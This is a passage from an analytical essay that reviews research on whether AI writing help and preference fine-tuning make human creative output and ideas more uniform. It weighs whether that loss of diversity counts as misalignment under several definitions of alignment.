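Whether readers benefit from AI-assisted stories depends on how often the plots repeat. Suppose AI help makes every story 8% better, but a story is worth half as much if the reader already knows its plot. Readers then benefit overall if fewer than about 15% of the stories are repeats. Someone who reads three stories a year may never notice a repeat, while an editor who reads three hundred submissions probably will. The share of repeats should grow as more writers use the same model, but each writer adds little to it, so none has a reason to stop using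 the model.

The benefit to the writers is less clear than the benefit to readers. Writers who were given AI ideas didn't rate their own stories higher than unaided writers rated theirs. If they benefit because readers or publishers prefer their work, they lose some of that benefit once their competitors use the same model.

### What tuning adds

Doshi and Hauser did not test a base model, so their result could come from people sharing any source of ideas. Padmakumar and He (2023) did test one in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model davinci, and a third with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. Writers using a model could press a key to see five possible continuations of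 their text, then accept one, edit it or ignore them all.

| | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay written by the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity between a model's five suggestions | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Similarity between essays' main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Main points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |

The last row depends on how alike two points must be to count as the same, but the tuned model's essays had the fewest distinct points at all four settings Padmakumar and He tried. Only the tuned model made a statistically significant difference. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested from each model, so the difference doesn't come from heavier use of the tuned one. Sentences that people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so the added similarity came from the text the tuned model supplied.

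This is the best evidence that tuning makes people's writing more alike, but it has limits. Essays written with the base model were slightly more alike than unaided ones. That increase was about a third as large as the tuned model's, and 100 essays per group may be too few to tell a small effect from none. As with the opinion surveys, comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Nobody rated the essays, so the study doesn't show whether the writers benefited from using the models.

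### How large is the effect on average?

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. They found that AI use made people's output more similar, and that the effect was small but reliable. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an increase of a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random piece made with AI would be more similar to others made with AI than a random piece made without it would be to others made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

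The estimate has shrunk as evidence has accumulated. A year earlier, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) had pooled six results from four studies and found an effect of 0.86, or 0.66 without one extreme result. Essays written entirely by a model show a much larger loss of variety than essays people write with a model's help. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. People who write with a model evidently restore much of the variety themselves.

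Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This complicates the case for harm, because a defined problem has fewer good solutions. If many people with AI help suggest running more buses at rush hour, it may be because the idea is good.

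In a few of the studies, people's new ideas were still more alike after they had stopped using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this as preliminary. If it holds up, it would be more worrying than the main result, because stopping AI use wouldn't be enough to restore the variety of people's ideas.

These averages describe particular ways of using AI, and other ways might do less harm. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies tried only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, and showed mainly that variety can fall. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, for example, every request for a sea story sent GPT-4 the same prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes giving models different personas, so that users start from different suggestions.

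### Has published writing become more alike?

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), a study of more than 880,000 texts published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Its best-known finding is that language models reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21–50%. Variance measures how much texts differ in complexity, so it can fall even if average complexity stays the same.

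The 21–50% figure comes from a controlled test, not from measuring changes in what people publish. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar, and compared each collection before and after. Because only the rewriting differed, the comparison can show that it caused the change. The results varied more widely than the headline range. Of the 12 combinations of model, source and instruction in the main comparison, 11 showed falls, the largest being 50%, and one showed a 23% rise.

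The test also didn't involve human users. A person who asks for a rewrite can reject parts of it, which might preserve more variety. The test didn't include a base model either, so it can't show whether preference fine-tuning was responsible.

For evidence about real writing, Sourati and colleagues tracked monthly variance from 2018 in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. They used a detector to estimate how many texts a model had written. Variance fell after ChatGPT's release in all three, but the details differ:

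- In research abstracts, variance was already falling before ChatGPT. Afterward it fell nearly three times as fast.
- On Reddit, nothing significant happened at the release, but a decline set in afterward.
- In local news, variance dropped at once, which is surprisingly early for an effect of adoption.

They then tested whether adding past AI use to variance's own history improved predictions of variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for news. This doesn't show that AI use caused the change, because something else, such as a change in who was posting, could have driven both trends. The Reddit test also used 20 months of history for each series to explain only 83 monthly figures, which leaves little data for estimating so many effects. In addition, the detector flags unusually predictable text, so if people's own writing had become more conventional, the estimated share of AI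 text might have risen too.

It is unclear how much this kind of loss matters. The rewriting changed style far more than content, and 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the originals. Classifiers also did six percentage points worse, on average, at inferring an author's age, politics or personality from the rewritten texts. This makes research harder for psychologists who study language, but it benefits people who don't want software to infer their politics.

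Ideas may be changing more than this measure can show. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models make wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike, as happened with the Olmo stories. They studied the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release.

### Models compared with web search

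People also use models to look up information, and some of the evidence there shows improvement. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop and events in 12 countries, with 200 differently worded requests per topic. They split the answers into 70 million factual claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated an effective number of distinct claims, much as the Vendi score does for answers.

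Diversity rose substantially between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen. The largest increases between generations came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. These were all tuned models, so tuning evidently doesn't have to make each generation less diverse than the last. But the top 40 Google results for each topic were still more diverse than any model. They contained the equivalent of 3,110 equally common claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, a gap of at least 18.7%. Letting models consult web pages before answering increased diversity considerably. Larger models tended to be less diverse than smaller ones.

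Pooling 200 requests is a sensible way to measure a collective effect, since it approximates what many people would learn between them by asking in their own words. The comparison with search is less realistic, because few people read 40 pages of results. If most readers stop after the first three pages, search might expose the public to fewer claims than GPT-5 does. Wright and colleagues also didn't check whether the claims were true, so a website full of errors would raise the score for search. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) counts only valid answers and explanations, and finds that leading models still often reduce a large range of them to a small standard set.

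Both results can be right. Models may now mention more facts about a topic than they did in 2022 and still explain it in the same few ways. For a student who wants to understand the fall of the Berlin Wall, the range of explanations probably matters more than the number of facts.

### What is variety good for?

Even if writing and ideas are becoming more alike, the collective argument needs a reason to care.

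John Stuart Mill gave some of the best-known arguments for diversity in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a way of life that suits one person may stifle another. He also thought that society learns from "experiments of living", because nobody can know in advance which ways of life are worth copying. His third argument was that people develop their judgment by making choices rather than merely following custom. Applied to writing, the second argument implies that odd and even failed novels have value beyond their readers' enjoyment, because later writers learn from them.

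Mill defended people's freedom to be different, and nobody forces a writer to accept a model's idea about a lighthouse. AI help could also lead to more of what Mill called experiments in living. Doshi and Hauser's weaker writers gained most from it, and some people who would never have finished a story may now finish one. But Mill worried about custom as well as law, because people can conform without anyone compelling them. A suggestion that most writers accept by default works much like a custom. On his view, the important question would be whether writers considered anything else before accepting it, and the studies didn't measure that.

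A second reason comes from group decisions. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter, and becomes more so as the group grows, if voters are each right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. Suppose 11 people, answering independently, each have a 60% chance of getting a question right. Their majority is right 75% of the time. Now suppose they all ask the same model, which is right 70% of the time, and adopt its answer. Each person is now more accurate, but the majority is less accurate, because whenever the model is wrong, all 11 votes are wrong.

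This is the clearest case of individuals gaining while the group loses, but the result depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is right 80% of the time, the group gains too. People's errors were also never fully independent, since people read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. The more their errors already overlapped, the less the group loses by sharing a model. So the argument is strongest for questions on which models are only slightly better than people and people's own mistakes differ widely. Forecasts and untested scientific hypotheses fit that description better than medical facts do.

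### When everyone relies on one system

Third, a shared system can fail everywhere at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the usual comparison with farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that every farmer plants. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different program to check prescriptions, and each program misses a certain dangerous combination of drugs 4% of the time. If the hospitals all switch to one program that misses it 2% of the time, expected misses fall by half. But if the misses used to be independent, all ten hospitals would almost never have missed the combination together. Now that happens 2% of the time, and when it does, no hospital is left to notice the mistake and warn the others.

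That may still be a good trade, because fewer patients come to harm on average and engineers can repair one program faster than ten. It is a bad one when simultaneous failures do much more damage than the same number of scattered failures, as when many banks misjudge the same loans.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm can leave firms worse off even without a sudden failure. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or buy a ranking from an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to choose the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would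 be better off if neither did.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three candidates and only the best is worth much. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's relative probability by 0.5 for the firms' own staff and by 0.45 for the algorithm. The staff then rank the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best candidate.

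| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms buy it and end up at 43.9%, when they could have had 44.2%. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person. With separate rankings, the second firm might correct the first one's mistake.

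The loss in this example is tiny and occurs only if the algorithm's first choice is right between about 59% and 62% of the time. Below that range, buying the algorithm is no longer always the better choice. Above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that the loss is limited in general. With any number of firms and sources of advice, if each firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the highest total that any combination of choices could achieve. (The earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.)

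Their proof compares the firms' actual hires with those under the best combination of choices. If other firms have already taken candidates who account for at least half of the best combination's value by the time a firm's turn comes, the actual hires include those candidates and are worth at least half of the best total. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available, and each firm could expect to collect its share by switching to the advice it would use in the best combination. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms together must already be getting at least that much.

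Half is a weak guarantee, though in the example the firms lose only about 2% compared with the best arrangement, in which one firm uses the algorithm and the other doesn't. The more important limit is that the guarantee assumes each source of advice is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. The possible loss is unbounded if a source can violate this assumption without limit. A model that reliably ranked a familiar idea above a better unfamiliar one would violate it, so the guarantee is least reassuring if typicality bias is real and strong.

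The hiring model also applies only where people compete for the same things. A second laboratory that tests the same hypothesis may add little, and a second publisher that launches the same plot may find the market full. But when two students hand in similar essays, neither loses anything to the other.

### Would any shared tool have this effect?

Tools made writing more uniform before anyone trained a model on preferences. Padmakumar and He cite an experiment by Arnold and colleagues in which predictive keyboards led people to write shorter image captions with fewer rare words. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers from 1980 to 2024, in which scientists who used AI benefited individually while the range of science narrowed. The AI these scientists used included traditional machine learning, which involves no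 chat model. The algorithm in the hiring example doesn't need preference tuning either.

One response is that language models differ in kind from earlier tools. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that earlier technologies mainly helped people store and find information, while language models take part in the reasoning and put it into words. A search engine may send everyone to the same page, but each reader still has to decide what to write about it. This suggests that language models could reduce diversity more than earlier tools did, but it doesn't suggest that preference tuning is the cause.

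People can share a tool without getting the same output. If a model chose each story idea at random from an enormous range, a million writers could use it and receive almost a million different ideas. Their stories would become more alike only to the extent that the model's suggestions were alike, and training directly affects that similarity. Padmakumar and He's results fit this explanation. Writers used both models about equally, but the tuned model's suggestions were nearly twice as similar to each other.

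A wider range of outputs wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Base models already rank common answers first, so even their random suggestions would tend toward the same answers for every user. Researchers could measure how much each stage of training adds to the problem by repeating the essay experiment with the base, SFT and DPO versions of one open model and having readers judge both single essays and whole collections.

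## Which definitions of alignment count the loss as misalignment?

If a model gives a million writers the same ten story ideas, whether it is misaligned depends on what developers ought to align it with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets, from a person's literal instructions to the moral values of a society. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups and society.

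### Five standards

The **developer's intention** is the easiest standard to check if the developer has written it down. Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution* says one reason for publishing the document is that it lets readers tell which of the model's behaviors are intended. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Anthropic wants its Claude models to favor approaches that don't lead to "a homogenization of views", because a model talking with so many people can affect society more than any one person could.

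A user's request can mean the words or the intention behind them. Gabriel illustrates the difference with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, a model that always returns 97 when asked for a random number supplies a number but misses the user's probable intention.

A user's **informed preference** is what they would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. Gabriel introduces this standard because people's actual choices can reflect ignorance, addiction or low expectations. People who have had few opportunities may come to want little. Similarly, though less seriously, someone who has only ever seen one coffee joke might be content with it.

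**Fair pooling** combines many people's preferences or values by a rule they could all accept. One way to find such a rule is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society, a thought experiment the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Giving everyone equal weight isn't always fair. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that judgments about harm might come mainly from the people most exposed to it.

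The **good of society** also includes people who never use the model. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), models that satisfy their users can still harm society, just as the pursuit of online engagement has harmed it by spreading misinformation. For output diversity, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* raises the concern that groups solve problems less well when their members think alike.

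Raters' choices don't directly measure any of these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a rater who marks one answer as more helpful is judging its quality as an answer of that kind, and usually not saying what they would want as a user. This weakens the claim that narrow models give people what they asked for, since developers asked the raters a different question. The ratings also date from one moment, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that a deployed model keeps optimizing for those ratings while its users change.

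### Four cases

Consider four ways in which a model might give everyone much the same output:

- Everyone who asks for the capital of Australia gets the answer Canberra.
- Everyone who asks for a coffee joke gets the one about the mugging.
- Everyone who asks how to reduce income inequality gets a recommendation to raise the minimum wage, with no mention of other policies.
- A million students get help with an essay on what schools should teach. Every essay improves, but they all make the same few arguments.

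The table shows whether the sameness counts as misalignment under each standard.

| Standard | Capital | Joke | Inequality | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's intention | No | Depends on the developer | Yes, if the developer wants balance | Yes, if the developer wants varied views |
| User's request | No | No | No, unless the user wanted the options | No |
| Informed preference | No | Only for users who ask repeatedly | Yes | For some students |
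| Fair pooling | No | Depends on the rule | Yes | Depends on which preferences count |
| Good of society | No | Barely | Yes | Yes, if the loss outweighs the better writing |

All five standards give the same result for the question about the capital, because it has one correct answer. If every user got the same wrong answer, the fault would be the error itself, and the consequences would be worse because everyone received it.

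The repeated joke is harder to judge. Christiano called the general loss of entropy intentional, and Anthropic's concern about homogenization is about views, so neither gives much reason to think it violates a developer's intention. Under fair pooling, whether it counts as misalignment depends on the pooling rule. With the earlier 80/20 split between two jokes, always telling the favorite pleases 80% of people but never the other 20%. Telling each joke half the time gives everyone a 50% chance of hearing the one they prefer.

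A rule that maximizes satisfaction therefore favors the single joke, while a rule that protects the worst-off favors the mixture. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil of ignorance would lean toward protecting the worst-off, but he is discussing who gains and loses from advanced AI in general. Giving up 30 percentage points of satisfaction to distribute jokes more equally seems a bad trade. The model could also tell both jokes or ask what the user finds funny.

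The inequality answer meets the request of someone who wanted a quick recommendation. On reflection, though, most people would presumably want to know about serious alternatives before choosing a policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that recognizes hard choices and helps a person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. The omission would also violate a fair pooling rule, because an answer can present all four policies even if a vote might have to select one. The misalignment comes from leaving out the other policies, so a balanced answer could be the same for everyone and still avoid it.

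For the essays, the answer depends largely on what each student wants. A student who only wants a better grade may be satisfied. Another might object if they learned that thousands of classmates had made the same argument, or might have wanted to work out their own view.

Pooling the students' preferences also requires deciding which preferences to count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from judgments about what is best overall. A student can want help with their own essay and still think it would be bad if everyone's essays became alike. Pooling only the personal preferences gives no reason to object to that sameness, but including the overall judgments might.

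Some of those judgments should arguably be left out. Gabriel warns that counting people's preferences about how others behave can restrict those others' freedom. One student's wish for more varied essays is a weak reason to give another student worse help, but a better reason to offer help that is equally good and more varied, if developers can provide it.

### Would better knowledge of preferences remove the harm?

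One way to tell whether a harm comes from a training error is to imagine that developers learned every rater's preferences about single answers perfectly, and that the model satisfied them all. If the harm would disappear, it came from how developers learned or combined those preferences. Otherwise, learning the same preferences more accurately can't fix it.

Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction. They list mode collapse among the failures that can occur even when the reward accurately reflects human evaluations, and they note that some preferences, such as a preference for gender balance, are about distributions. But they call mode collapse "tractable", meaning developers could address it with better methods within RLHF, while they consider one reward function's inability to represent a diverse society a fundamental limitation.

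The table shows the test's results for examples from earlier sections, with and without the assumption that the model also satisfies each user's preferences about sets of outputs.

| Harm | If the model satisfies preferences about single answers | If it also satisfies each user's preferences about sets |
|---|---|---|
| Every story ends at a wedding | Disappears | Disappears |
| Low-income students don't hear about the Pell Grant | Disappears | Disappears |
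| One writer gets the same idea ten times | Remains | Disappears |
| A million writers get the same ten ideas | Remains | Remains |

Nobody wanted every story to end at a wedding, so a correct reward would have prevented that pattern. The Pell Grant example counts as misalignment only because the test requires the model to satisfy each student. A model trained on a pooled score that perfectly reproduced the majority's choices would still leave out the grant.

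The test's main weakness is that a harm that survives the first version may come from missing data. The repeated idea survives only because developers never collected the writer's preference for ten different ideas, so it is still misalignment by the standard of informed preference. Only the second version can show whether a harm comes from missing data.

The last column is partly guesswork because there is so little evidence about which sets people prefer. In the last row, the harm remains because it falls on readers, not on the writers whose preferences the model satisfies.

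If the test were extended again to include everyone's preferences about what everyone else receives, any harm that anyone objects to would count as an unmet preference. The test would then no longer distinguish failing to serve users from harming other people.

The test also can't show whether raters' liking for familiar text is a bias, because it takes their preferences as given. If raters choose the mugging joke by mistake, a model that perfectly satisfies their preferences repeats the mistake. A harm can also survive the test when the model has not served its user well, as the repeated 97 shows.

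### Is homogenization a central safety problem?

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, by the independent researcher Ian Rios-Sialer, makes the strongest claim for treating loss of output diversity as misalignment. The paper, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026, argues largely from queer theory that homogenization should be a central safety concern.

Its main concept is normativity, roughly the pull toward whatever a society treats as the default. People who fit the default have a familiar path to follow, and there is plenty of writing about lives like theirs. Other people appear less in the text that models learn from, so a model that amplifies common patterns may leave them out of its output entirely. Rios-Sialer argues that everyone loses when this happens, because rare cases and people at the margins are important sources of knowledge and invention.

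Measuring normativity starts with choosing which features of a text matter. Each output gets a score from 0 to 1 on every feature, and the model's default for a prompt is its average score on each feature. An output's "deviance" is the square root of its average squared distance from that default. Outputs are homogenized when a few features dominate and the outputs cluster closely around the default.

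In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to write a short, realistic love story about a nurse. In four of the five conditions, the story had to continue from a fixed opening. The model wrote 201 stories per condition, and three language models judged the nurse's gender and the kind of couple. The table gives their average scores as percentages.

| Fixed opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
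|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 72.6% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2.3% | 91.7% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 3.5% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 86.7% | 11.6% | 68.3% | 19.9% |

When the opening wasn't fixed, the nurse was almost always called Sarah. A story about a woman who marries a man has a deviance of about 0.14 from the default in the first row, compared with about 0.93 for a story about a man who marries a man. The default was so strong that some stories made the nurse a woman even after the words "his partner", usually by introducing a man who then met a female nurse.

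These results show a narrow default, but they can't show that preference fine-tuning caused it, because the experiment had no base model for comparison. Rios-Sialer attributes homogenization primarily to models amplifying dominant patterns in their training text, and secondarily to later training. Most real nurses are women, so a majority of female nurses isn't a fault in a realistic story. The near absence of men and the complete absence of same-sex couples in the first condition are better evidence of a loss.

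The last row also shows why more variety isn't always an improvement. Stories that began with "his partner" had the highest average deviance of the five conditions, 0.62, compared with 0.04 for "her partner". But part of that variety came from an association between male nurses and same-sex relationships, which the paper treats as a bias. One of its proposed diversity scores is highest when all four features are equally common, which would require half the couples to be same-sex. Developers can add constraints and other targets to the framework, so it depends heavily on who chooses them.

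The paper accepts that some homogenization is good, such as when developers make toxic answers rare, and calls this "healthy mode collapse". It is concerned with the unintended loss of diversity that accompanies the intended change.

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, describes this kind of intended narrowing as "relatively mild and benign". The description applies mainly to prompts that could lead to harmful answers. Fine-tuning concentrates the model's probability on acceptable replies, so the model refuses different dangerous requests in nearly the same words. The two papers largely agree about these refusals.

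The definitions differ more on side effects. Millière's "innocuous example" is the same habit of writing rhymed four-line stanzas that spoiled the imitations of Whitman. Calling it innocuous fits Millière's standard, which is that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. A rhymed poem can be all three, unless the user wanted free verse. But this standard applies to one answer at a time, so it doesn't count the loss of poems that users never receive.

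Neither paper measures how much harm a narrow default does. Rios-Sialer argues that small losses of variety could add up to a gradual loss of human influence over culture, and compares the risk to the damage done by social media. That is possible, but the experiment with nurses doesn't test it, and the average effect of AI use on the similarity of people's work has been small so far. The evidence better supports Rios-Sialer's more modest proposal that developers include measures of diversity in their safety reports.

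Millière's wider argument is also a reason not to rely on even the benign kind of narrowing for safety. Carefully written prompts can still make a tuned model produce the text that training taught it to avoid. A model that gives a narrow range of answers in ordinary use can therefore still produce a much wider range of harmful ones for an attacker.

### What depends on the label

The choice of standard affects who has to act. Korinek and Balwit argue that direct alignment problems mainly call for better implementation, whereas social alignment problems usually come from conflicts between individual and group goals and need governance. If a reward model gives high scores to jargon that users dislike, its developer can fix the model and users benefit. If essay help makes a million students argue alike, a developer that makes each student's help slightly less effective to increase variety may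 lose students to a competitor. Schools could change their assignments, and regulators or groups of developers could set shared standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor many AI systems over one that serves humanity's combined preferences. Each system would follow standards that the people affected have negotiated for its role. This could preserve variety by letting different systems serve different purposes. But models from different companies already give similar answers to open-ended requests, so having more systems would help only if developers also made them behave differently.

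The standard also determines what to measure. Comparing a reward model with human ratings can test only preferences about single answers. Testing preferences about sets of answers requires the kind of experiment proposed earlier, and researchers can detect a social harm only by comparing outputs across many users and models. They should also report which prompts and features a diversity score covers, since Rios-Sialer found that adding the words "his partner" revealed a bias that did not show up with the plain request.

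Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining 1,000 users who all send the same message, because the model's responses work "more like policies than individual choices". It applies this exercise to risky requests, such as a question about which household chemicals form a dangerous gas. The exercise could also help with loss of diversity if we apply it to a request for a story and consider which collection of 1,000 stories is best.

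Better reward models would help most with errors about single answers and with groups whose needs a pooled score hides. They would help with sets of answers only if developers collected preferences about whole sets and used a training method that can reward them. They wouldn't stop a low β from turning a modest majority into near certainty, or restore variety that a model loses by imitating narrow examples during SFT.

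Safety researchers have a reason to monitor narrowing even if they don't consider it misalignment, because it can hide errors in the reward model. Casper and colleagues describe how this can happen when developers train the reward model on ratings of the assistant's own latest outputs. If the reward model wrongly gives latte jokes a low score, the assistant tells fewer of them, and raters have fewer chances to correct the score. Once the assistant stops telling them, new ratings can't reveal the mistake. The same process could hide a more serious error, such as a low score for answers that admit uncertainty.
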